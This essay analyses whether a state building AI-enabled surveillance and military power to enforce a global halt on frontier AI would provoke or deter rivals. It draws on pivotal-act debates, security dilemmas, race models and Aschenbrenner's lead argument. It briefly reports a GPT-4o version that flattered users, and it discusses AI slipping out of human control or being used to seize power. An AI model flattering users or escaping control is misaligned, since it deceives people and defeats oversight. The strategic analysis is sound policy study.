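# Does seeking the AI power to enforce a halt provoke rivals or deter them?

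## What enforcement capability is and why the time before it exists matters

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The leading AI companies are openly working towards both. Some researchers think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that the sensible response is a halt, meaning a worldwide stop to work on the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI. But a halt protects nobody if one capable country carries on.

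Governments could deal with that country by treaty, with the major powers inspecting one another. Or a single state, perhaps with a few allies, could use its own AI to build enforcement capability, meaning the surveillance and military power to detect frontier AI projects anywhere and stop them against their owners' will. The enforcing power is the state or coalition that seeks or holds that capability. A rival is a state that would be subject to the enforcement and can resist it. In most writing on the subject, the enforcing power is the United States and the rival is China.

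No state has this capability today, and none could acquire it overnight. Rivals would therefore know it was coming before it arrived, and their response in the meantime could turn a plan for a halt into a faster race or a war.

### From the pivotal act to a national project

AI safety researchers developed the idea under the name "pivotal act". Arbital is an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its entry *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The time scale is meant to exclude work that is merely useful, such as curing cancer. The entry compares AI development to dealing through a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. A pivotal act is like a card that stops any more aces from appearing, which matters far more than slowing the deal by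 one per cent. One of the entry's candidates is a limited AI that can prevent hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), more bluntly described an AI that could "burn all GPUs", the chips that do most AI computation. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) quotes the passage and objects that a laboratory with such a plan would frighten its competitors into desperate measures. Critch preferred that many companies and states each build part of the protection, such as a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down machines running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the devices, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that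 refused. He wrote that he had talked of burning chips to be frank about how scary these things are.

The same questions apply when the actor is a government. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario they call the US National Project. The US government starts with seemingly modest steps, helping AI companies with security and restricting exports of AI chips. It then takes growing control of AI development by nationalising developers, backing one of them or forming a partnership. The project uses AI systems to do AI research, hoping for a feedback loop that ends in superintelligence. If that works and the superintelligence does what its makers intend, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. It could then quash competing AI projects and perhaps force other nations into a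 US-led regime. Barnett and Scher compare the project's scale to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program, each of which cost about half a per cent of US GDP in its peak years.

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, oppose this path. They call it extremely dangerous and rate its risks of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order all as high. The first item on their list of ways it could fail is China getting ahead. They describe the path because they think the US government is likely to try it and because influential people, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have described versions of it. They want an international "off switch", the shared technical and legal means to stop AI development, and then a halt by agreement.

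The project does not have to aim at superintelligence to produce enforcement capability. Barnett and Scher suggest that it may be much safer to aim at one specific strategic capability than to build a superintelligence and hope that it invents something decisive. They also raise the possibility that the project decides its own race is too dangerous and turns to designing the technology for enforcing a halt. This version appeals to people who want a halt but have given up hope of a treaty. However, a foreign government would find it very hard to distinguish from the version that ends in domination, because most of the steps are the same.

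### The parts of the capability

Stopping a foreign AI project against its owner's will takes four abilities, and a state could have some of them without the others.

An enforcing power has to find the compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. Under a treaty, manufacturers could report their shipments and inspectors could count chips. An enforcing power facing an unwilling rival gets none of that help inside the rival's borders and has to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted signals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate by the researchers Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount, and that 10,000 to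 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.

The enforcer also has to know what the machines are doing, since a data centre may be running weather forecasts rather than training AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which ought to raise suspicion. But that check depends on a declaration, and a rival that rejects the arrangement won't make one. Intelligence agencies can look for network traffic typical of large training runs. Barnett and Scher consider it an open research question whether agencies could recognise a training run by monitoring the nearby power grid. Identifying what the machines are doing may be the hardest of the four abilities to exercise from outside.

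Disabling the compute gets the most attention. The enforcing power might use hacking, sabotage on the ground, electromagnetic pulses or bombs, and Barnett and Scher leave open whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. It needs to be able to do this repeatedly, because a country that can make or smuggle chips will replace the ones it loses.

Enforcement also requires the ability to withstand retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival may respond with force if its data centres are disabled, and Barnett and Scher list as one possible failure a superintelligence that still cannot prevent a nuclear response. A state that has the other three abilities but lacks this one could start a war it may not survive.

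Of these, a rival would almost certainly notice the compute that the enforcing power gathers for itself first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts, and loads of that size usually come with substations and construction crews. Barnett and Scher say American agencies should watch China for data centres, chip production, and experts who have stopped publishing or dropped out of public view. Chinese agencies can watch for the same things in America.

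These early signs are ambiguous, though, because companies also build data centres to make money. Barnett and Scher think that leaving AI to private firms alarms China less than a military project would, since it looks like business as usual. Tools for reading and hacking foreign systems leave little to photograph. Defences against retaliation, such as missile interceptors and submarine-hunting fleets, are large and hard to explain away, but they may come late. So a rival would probably see the foundations early but understand their purpose only later, unless the government announced a Manhattan Project for AI.

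### The window

The window is the time between rivals learning of the buildup and the capability being ready for use.

| Stage | What the enforcing power can do | What the rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Build compute and AI systems; it cannot yet stop anyone | Anything it could do before, now with a reason to hurry |
| Partial capability | Find and disable many foreign projects, but miss some, and not block retaliation | Retaliate, and keep some compute out of reach |
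| Full capability | Find, read and disable any frontier project and survive the response | Comply, or resist at little cost to the enforcing power |

The middle row is the difficult case because the rival has strong evidence that enforcement is coming and still has the means to try to prevent it. For example, the enforcing power might be able to disable nine in ten of the rival's large data centres but not stop its missiles.

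Neither end of the window has an exact date. It opens later if the buildup stays secret. Barnett and Scher mention that the United States and China could conceivably avoid war because American secrecy kept China from knowing that an AGI project exists. If the secret held to the end, there would be no window. As for when it closes, *towards mutually assured cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, holds that people will probably recognise the moment AI became decisive only in hindsight. A rival would have to guess how much time it had left. The enforcing power would have to guess too, because only actual retaliation could fully test its ability to withstand it.

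How long a rival is willing to wait depends on what it could lose. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states need not act at the first ambiguous sign of menace if they can withstand being cheated and a surprise attack cannot destroy them. A state that expects permanent subordination if it waits too long has very little margin for error. Jervis notes that a state that trusts the wrong neighbour can, at worst, lose its sovereignty.

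### Fear, timing and promises

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Jervis illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its sea lanes open. It saw a strong German fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain, because a German victory at sea would open Britain to invasion, while a British victory could not bring an army closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but he argues that the British overlooked how their own fleet threatened Germany's colonies and trade in every quarrel, whatever Britain intended.

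Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and the two kinds of arms look alike. European leaders before 1914 believed they were close to this situation. Jervis adds that the technology of the day actually favoured defence, but the leaders' mistaken belief was enough to produce arms races and a rush to mobilise.

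Offensive and defensive arms are often hard to tell apart, though Jervis thinks a Spanish diplomat of the interwar years went too far in saying that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". A purely defensive weapon, most plainly a fort, keeps the enemy out of one's territory without being able to enter his. By that test, enforcement capability is offensive whatever its motive, because its whole function is to reach into other countries. Even the shield against retaliation counts as offensive, because when two nuclear states deter each other, the one that takes its own cities out of danger gains the freedom to change the status quo by force. Jervis expects other states to grow apprehensive and arm when a state becomes invulnerable by outgrowing them.

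Jervis counts it as a benefit when offensive arms are recognisable and slow to build, because peaceful states then get a warning and have time for countermeasures. A power building the capability to enforce a halt would give its rivals the same warning before it could enforce one, and would have to face their countermeasures.

A preventive attack aims to stop a future shift in power when no enemy attack is imminent. A preemptive attack is launched in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. If China bombed a half-finished American data centre because of what it might make possible in two years, that would be preventive. If China fired because it saw American forces preparing to disable Chinese data centres that night, that would be preemptive. Writers on AI often confuse the two. *towards mutually assured cooperation* warns that rivals have reason to act "pre-emptively", but the attack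 it describes is preventive because the target has not yet crossed the decisive threshold. The difference affects when an attack is likely, since the motive for prevention lasts as long as the shift in power can still be stopped, while the motive for preemption arises in a crisis.

A promise of restraint from the enforcing power would face the commitment problem, which is that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Washington might promise Beijing to use its new systems only against frontier AI projects, but a later president who wanted a concession over Taiwan would still have those systems. Jervis makes the general point that decision makers cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. Barnett and Scher find a version of this problem in pledges to share the benefits of AI. They think hard commitments are probably technically infeasible,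 which leaves soft ones.

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. If an attacker destroys every silo and airfield a country has, but four of that country's missile submarines are still at sea, the attacker's cities are still in danger and the attack was probably a mistake. Jervis valued such submarines because one side's submarines do not threaten the other's, and each side can build as many as it likes without forcing the other to respond. The ability to find submarines does threaten them, and it is one of the abilities an enforcing power would most want from its AI.

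### What rivals might do

Critics of an open bid for enforcement capability fear four responses.

- Rivals may race: Barnett and Scher expect that a US National Project could spur China into an arms race.
- They may hide their compute, for instance in mines or on the seabed, two options that *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares.
- They may disperse it, training models across many small clusters that are harder to find than one large site.
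- Or they may strike, by sabotage or by war, while they still can.

The opposing claim is that a large and obvious enough lead makes all four pointless, so rivals give way. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* makes a related argument for treaties. It imagines several great powers declaring that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and reckons that even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. But those powers would be giving up the same thing they forbid. A single enforcing power would still be building advanced AI during the window while preparing to deny it to everyone else. Its rivals would give way only if they both believed the threat and could tolerate the motive.

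## The case that an open bid makes rivals race, hide or attack

Rivals can react to a plan long before anyone carries it out. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory does harm just by planning a pivotal act, in which it would use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by hacking, wrecking hardware or making threats. He thought such a plan turns competition into a winner-takes-all contest, in which other laboratories take more risks. He also expected departing staff to talk about the plan, and competitors to worry about their physical safety once they learned that the laboratory was prepared to break into their property.

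Critch also expected trouble inside the laboratory, which would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Once the laboratory had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use that system before competitors could intervene or prepare a defence. He accepted emergency devices for destroying hardware, as long as AGI developers did not plan them. The developers could instead show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

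John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, was unconvinced. In the comments he noted that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though everyone can see why it is frightening. He doubted that demonstrations of AI would do better. He accepted that aiming for a unilateral act brings the problems Critch described, but still thought it far easier than getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act as if it came out of nowhere, when nobody could build such a project without spreading fear and panic. Wentworth saw the point but still thought a unilateral attempt was more likely to succeed by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after the other players had reacted. About a year later he softened his view somewhat, because the world had moved marginally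 closer to governments stopping AI work.

Wentworth was right that a list of problems is not a comparison. But he didn't explain how he arrived at his orders of magnitude, and they cover only the chance of success. The harm from failure matters too, and it is much greater for a state than for a company. Suppose a unilateral bid had a 20% chance of working and a treaty 2%, but one in three failed bids ended in war. The bid would be ten times more likely to work, but it would also carry a more than one in four chance of war, whereas a failed treaty negotiation mostly leaves things as they were.

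Another commenter doubted that such intentions change much, because the incentives to race are already so strong. That seems fair for companies, which race for money whatever their competitors intend, but it is less convincing for a government that has not yet decided to race.

### Why a limited purpose does not reassure

A commenter in the same discussion asked what a team would do the day after melting the world's GPUs. The commenter argued that every government would regard the team as an enemy and countries would start rebuilding the chip factories, so the team would need an AI able to defeat every military on Earth. Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips achieves little without some way to prevent new ones. He thought a war might be avoided by using propaganda or tiny machines that eat GPUs and are hard to get rid of, but he offered these as illustrations only.

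A state would find the commenter's conclusion harder to avoid. A force that can get into any Chinese data centre, disable it and survive the retaliation can do the same to a missile base or a ministry. China's leaders would have to ask what else its owner might demand of them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but think this may not matter much, because a government that believes in the threat could decide that risking nuclear war is better than waiting.

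American advocates have given rivals little reason to believe that the US wants AI power only to enforce a halt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points to Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who read that would probably doubt that the Americans only want to inspect data centres.

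An American promise to limit how it uses the capability faces a commitment problem. A rival can learn something from the promise only if even the most aggressive American government it can imagine would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise an aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until the capability was ready and then break it.

Patell and Guest explain why C is likely to be too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seems to gain from it. Other countries can punish a promise-breaker by treating it differently next time, but only if they are still in a position to do so. Even a large sum of money put up as a guarantee might look trivial after AI had transformed the economy. Patell and Guest use the term "power shift problem" for the fact that a state's behavior under today's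 constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them. They add a "type shift problem", which is that the leadership may change, or the same leaders may want different things once dominance is within reach. Katzke and Futerman similarly conclude that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh the stakes when one side's survival is in question.

The argument weakens if the rival is unsure of the threat. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to trample China. If Chinese leaders gave each of these an even chance and treated them as independent, they would put the danger at one in eight. A gesture of restraint that halved the third probability would lower the danger to one in sixteen, which might be enough to keep them from doing anything drastic. Patell and Guest think this kind of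 uncertainty makes reassurance more feasible, and more so if the rival expects the advantage to be temporary.

An open bid for enforcement capability reduces this uncertainty, though, because the United States is announcing that it thinks a decisive advantage is possible and is trying to get one. If those two chances rose to 90% each while the third stayed at 50%, the danger would be about 40%. The enforcing power therefore has to offer the most reassurance when its promises are least credible.

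Katzke and Futerman think a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of great-power war only if its rivals didn't grasp what superintelligence means, didn't know about the project, or thought they had a good enough chance of winning. An open bid rules out the first two conditions. The third requires a close race, which leaves almost no time for safety. Good security would stop rivals from stealing the research to keep up, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

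### Hiding calls for more surveillance

A rival that expects enforcement has reason to conceal its compute even if it has no plans for a superintelligence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller explains that a project that fears attack can harden its facilities, conceal them and make them easier to replace, so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. The same measures would protect a rival against an enforcing power.

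They would also give the enforcing power more to do. As long as frontier AI needs a few enormous buildings, satellites can do much of the searching. If the rival moves some of its chips underground and splits up the rest, the enforcing power has to search ordinary buildings, monitor the networks that connect them and recruit people who work there. Small data centres far outnumber very large ones, and searching them would mean searching universities, banks and government offices.

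The rival cannot know that the searchers care only about AI. It sees a foreign power mapping its computers, communications and staff, and that map would be just as useful for planning an invasion. So it hides more, including things it would otherwise have left in the open, and the enforcing power has to search even harder, which creates a security dilemma over surveillance.

Arms control has a well-known version of this difficulty. Katzke and Futerman take it from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms treaties are rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to help an attacker. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Both are true of AI, and in their chapter for Kreps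 and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe conclude that monitoring it would mean prying into states' military and economic secrets. A state can bargain over what inspectors see under a treaty, but a power enforcing a halt would collect whatever information it could.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence in particular. They expect such a project to need the very largest data centres, which stand out from most civilian AI and can be kept apart from military computing. Fairly light monitoring would then be enough, and the spiral might never start. But they are describing states that have agreed to be monitored, and they acknowledge that control gets harder if developers learn to train a superintelligence across scattered sites or with much less compute. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think better algorithms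 will probably make widely available hardware sufficient in the long run. More surveillance would then be needed even if nobody hid anything.

### Whether a government project alarms rivals more

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US National Project could fail. Rivals would contribute to four of these failures, though Barnett and Scher don't sort them by cause.

| Failure | Example from Barnett and Scher | What a rival contributes |
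|---|---|---|
| Insufficient US lead | China overtakes the United States | It races |
| Proliferation | Terrorists use advanced AI to make biological weapons | Little |
| War | Russia threatens nuclear war over an attempted intelligence explosion | It threatens, sabotages or attacks |
| Hardware or software limits | AI progress needs more compute than the United States owns | Little |
| Misalignment | A rushed project loses control of its AI | It supplies the time pressure |
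| No decisive advantage | Sabotage or war stops the decisive technology | It attacks, or keeps a working nuclear deterrent |
| Governance failure | Someone uses the AI to seize power at home | Little |

The National Project hopes to start a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. The example in the war row involves Russia, which is not a leading AI power. A state that is far behind in the race can still make it very dangerous.

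Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under the National Project but only medium in a "light-touch" world, where private companies carry on and the government mostly stays out. In the light-touch world, the United States gives no overt sign that it means to disempower China, so China feels no pressure to race or to sabotage American projects. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a negotiated halt, which they rate as low risk. Still, the comparison is a problem for anyone who wants the capability to enforce a halt, because it is hard to seek that capability without giving such a sign.

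Some evidence suggests that the difference is smaller than it looks. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts repeatedly connected the company's success with American state power, even though DeepMind was a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. If they made that connection over a board game, private ownership may not reassure China for long once AI systems have obvious military uses. Barnett and Scher themselves call the light-touch world untenable, because they expect governments to step in as AI begins to affect national security.

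### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

People who favour racing often agree that mutual restraint would be better but say it is unattainable because each side would cheat. Katzke and Futerman think this misdescribes the choice. They model two states that can each race to build superintelligence or hold back, and they score the outcomes, with higher numbers being better.

| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
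|---|---|---|
| State A restrains itself | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| State A races | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If you read the row player first, their table pairs the numbers for the two mixed outcomes in reverse, but their argument works only with the pairing shown here.

If B holds back, A gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by holding back and 1 by racing. Each state therefore wants to do what it expects the other to do, which game theorists call a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and a much worse one in which both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only stable outcome is that both race.

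The payoffs also determine how much A must trust B. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Restraint is worth 10p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above one half. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate the threshold, but they make the general point that the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less certain each side has to be that the other will hold back, so verification can be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

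In this model, an open bid for enforcement capability through superintelligence does badly. By announcing the bid, A tells B that A is racing. B's estimate of p drops to almost zero, and racing becomes B's best reply even if B would gladly have held back. The bid could therefore cause the Chinese race that its supporters cite to justify it.

The argument depends on its numbers, especially the low payoff of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that winning is worth so little because of dangers that follow from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence can overpower every military, rivals have reason to attack before it is finished. An AI that strong would also be catastrophic for its makers if they lost control of it, and a decisive lead probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, which is when safety methods have the least time to catch up. Even if the makers kept control,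 the few people in charge would hold a decisive advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could understand all this and still race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and so a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens humanity. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, which would end in either the same disaster or Chinese dominance. A government that considers both outcomes equally bad will choose the 10% risk. But this calculation treats the 20% risk as fixed. If American restraint, with some inspection, brought it below 10%, the same government would hold back. The calculation also leaves out the chance that racing starts a war.

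*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes down on the side of the prisoner's dilemma. In its model each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its opponent's capability:

U = m₁ − ψm₂

Here m₁ is the country's own capability, m₂ is the opponent's, and ψ is a positive number that measures how much the opponent's capability hurts the country. Whatever the opponent does, a country that slows down to make its AI safer lowers m₁ and so lowers its own security. So every country races and settles for less safety than would be best for the world.

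The result follows because the formula assigns no penalty to a country that loses control of its own AI, the danger that makes restraint attractive to Katzke and Futerman. The paper's reason for the omission is that strategic defeat is an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. That may accurately describe how many governments think. The choice between the two games therefore depends less on mathematics than on whether leaders believe that winning the race could kill them.

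A bid that is safer for its maker may be harder for either side to give up. Barnett and Scher suggest aiming at one specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence. That would reduce the risk of losing control, but it would also make winning more attractive. If the payoff for racing alone rose from 2 to 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

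### Speed and corner-cutting

A government that wants the power to enforce a halt on dangerous AI has to build advanced AI first, and a race would make it hurry. Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that companies under competitive pressure already cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the time each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers had a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, a fault Brundage thinks the company could have found before release. He also cites RAND's finding that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out the best state hackers.

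This evidence is about commercial competition in 2025. It doesn't prove that a government project would behave the same way, since governments can be slow and cautious buyers. Brundage replies that the disadvantages of caution will become intolerable once other states stop being cautious.

He is especially worried about how speed would affect a crisis. In a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, automated military systems would react to each other and do serious damage before any human understood what was happening. A state might also attack because it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the two sides had decades to develop deterrence theory, hotlines and inspections. AI could change the military balance within weeks or months, so a leader might have to decide with incomplete information and no settled understanding of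 what the other side would tolerate. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume, thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race could be safer.

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing into three kinds: a rival might overtake, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of AI altogether. They attribute much of the risk of war to miscalculation. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, and tests of it are unreliable, so two rivals could both expect to win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A weaker state that was losing ground might hand its nuclear launch decisions to a machine, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system.

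A halt is meant to prevent humans from losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make that loss more likely, because racing leaves less time for safety research, draws people and money away from it, and makes the United States and China less willing to share what they learn. A bid for enforcement capability would therefore increase the risk it was supposed to remove, at least until the enforcement worked.

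### How likely an attack is

Preventive war is the feared response that Rendall and colleagues doubt most. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computers that appear to be doing no harm.

They think these reasons could be outweighed. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the balance of power shift, and a state might do so again if it clearly saw that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. War could also start in a more familiar way, over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a conflict, even if neither side had planned it as an attack on an AI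 project.

Few things would weaken the reasons for doubt as quickly as an open bid. Data centres no longer look harmless once their owner has said that they will produce the means to disable everyone else's, and foreign leaders will find it harder to treat superintelligence as science fiction when Washington is spending heavily on it. There is still less reason to expect an attack than a race, because attacking a nuclear power is a desperate measure, whereas China might want to build more data centres anyway.

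Rendall and colleagues think the race has yet to begin in earnest. They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China does not talk or act in public as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They note that the United States has not consistently acted like a racer either, since it has allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They fear that China will feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is on. Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a state with a secret programme would look much the same. But if they are right, an open bid could destroy a good deal of existing restraint.

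The bid could also provoke rivals and then fail. Mateusz, writing at Convergence Analysis, the research group to which Katzke belongs, argues in a post that a bid for decisive advantage looks attractive only if one assumes the rest of the world will not react. If the advantage turns out to be unattainable, the United States might have a real lead, enough to bargain harder or to win a war with terrible losses, but not enough to impose its will without such losses. China would meanwhile have begun a programme of its own.

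The United States might not use a lead of that kind. Mateusz points out that it did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, when it was well ahead, and did not attack North Korea in the early 2000s. China's leaders know this history and could reasonably suspect that the United States would build most of an enforcement capability and then hold back from using it. In that case, it would have started a race without obtaining a halt.

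## The case that a fast and clear lead deters rivals

How a rival reacts to an American bid for the AI power to enforce a halt may depend on how far behind it is. If China is six months behind, it has a reason to race. Supporters of a large lead think China would give up if it were several years behind and knew it.

Four separate claims support that hope, and any of them could be true without the others:

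- Racing becomes pointless, because the rival can't catch up.
- Attacking becomes hopeless, because the leader can block or survive anything the rival tries.
- The leader can afford to offer terms that the rival would rather accept than fight.
- Speed shortens the period in which everyone is frightened and unsure, so there is less time for something to go wrong.

The United States could widen its AI lead over China without speeding up, by denying China chips, and speeding up would not widen the lead if China copied everything it did. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want democracies to host most of the world's AI data centres, but they say this requires a shift in relative progress rather than a faster buildout overall. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were already in the United States. Dodge and Hochberg (2026),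 in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude instead that going as quickly as possible is the only plausible way for the United States to keep its edge in AI weapons.

### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for a large lead in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was. He also thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear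 weapons before the rival fired them, which is the most disputed part of his case.

Aschenbrenner wants the lead for safety as well as victory. With a lead of two months, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion. With two years, it could use some of that time for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months halfway through or by moving a large share of its compute to alignment research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting non-proliferation and safety rules. He expects China to agree because it will know it can't win.

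He thinks a treaty before that point is unrealistic, because if a few months' lead could settle everything, each side would be too tempted to break the treaty with a crash programme. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained very little.

The Gulf War is a poor example of deterrence, because the coalition's superiority won the war but didn't prevent it. Saddam Hussein had months of warning and a United Nations deadline, and he still kept his army in Kuwait. Either he misjudged how much stronger the coalition was or he preferred defeat to backing down. It is also easier to win battles than to make an opponent obey. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, in Afghanistan and in its later war in Iraq,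 and failed each time to get the political outcome it wanted.

A rival may also find it hard to tell that it has lost. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the best model in September and lose first place in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance if one country can break into weapons systems that the other can't defend or repair. Chinese leaders who were ahead in robotics and electricity could see an American lead in models and sincerely believe they hadn't lost.

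Aschenbrenner, who now runs an investment fund, told his investors in November 2026 to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026). He also expects 2027 alone to bring roughly as much progress as the previous three years, according to a Chinese report on the letter, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (Huxiu, 2026). The fund's largest unlisted holding is Anthropic, so he has a financial stake in the forecast. If he is right, each month of lead matters more than it used to, since six months at that pace would equal a year and a half of earlier progress. But for the United States to have a two-year lead in 2028, China's best systems that year would have to be no better than the American systems of 2026.

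### When a follower drops out

Economists worked out when a lead makes racing pointless long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, examines when a patent race stays competitive and when it becomes a monopoly. It finds that under some conditions even a tiny head start makes the other firm quit. The result depends on whether the firm behind can leapfrog, meaning become the favourite to finish first.

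Suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth 100, and each year of research costs 10. The leader needs four more years and the follower needs five. The leader can watch the follower, and it has good reason to keep going because it will earn 60 after costs. If both keep going, the follower spends 40 over four years and gets nothing, so it quits. The leader can then slow down. Aschenbrenner's argument needs both steps, because the lead has to drive the rival out before the leader can safely take time for caution.

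The logic fails if the follower can overtake the leader. It might advance unseen for a while, have a lucky breakthrough or, in AI, steal the leader's work. Aschenbrenner himself describes how China could catch up. He expected American algorithms to be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but he thought that the key ideas could be explained in a one-hour phone call and that laboratory security was too weak to protect them. If a spy stole the weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, China would not have to train one itself. China could also outbuild the United States, having added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as America has in total.

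Theft is still a serious worry, because a lead that a rival can steal gives little deterrence and no safety margin. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He argues that the laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and the American laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

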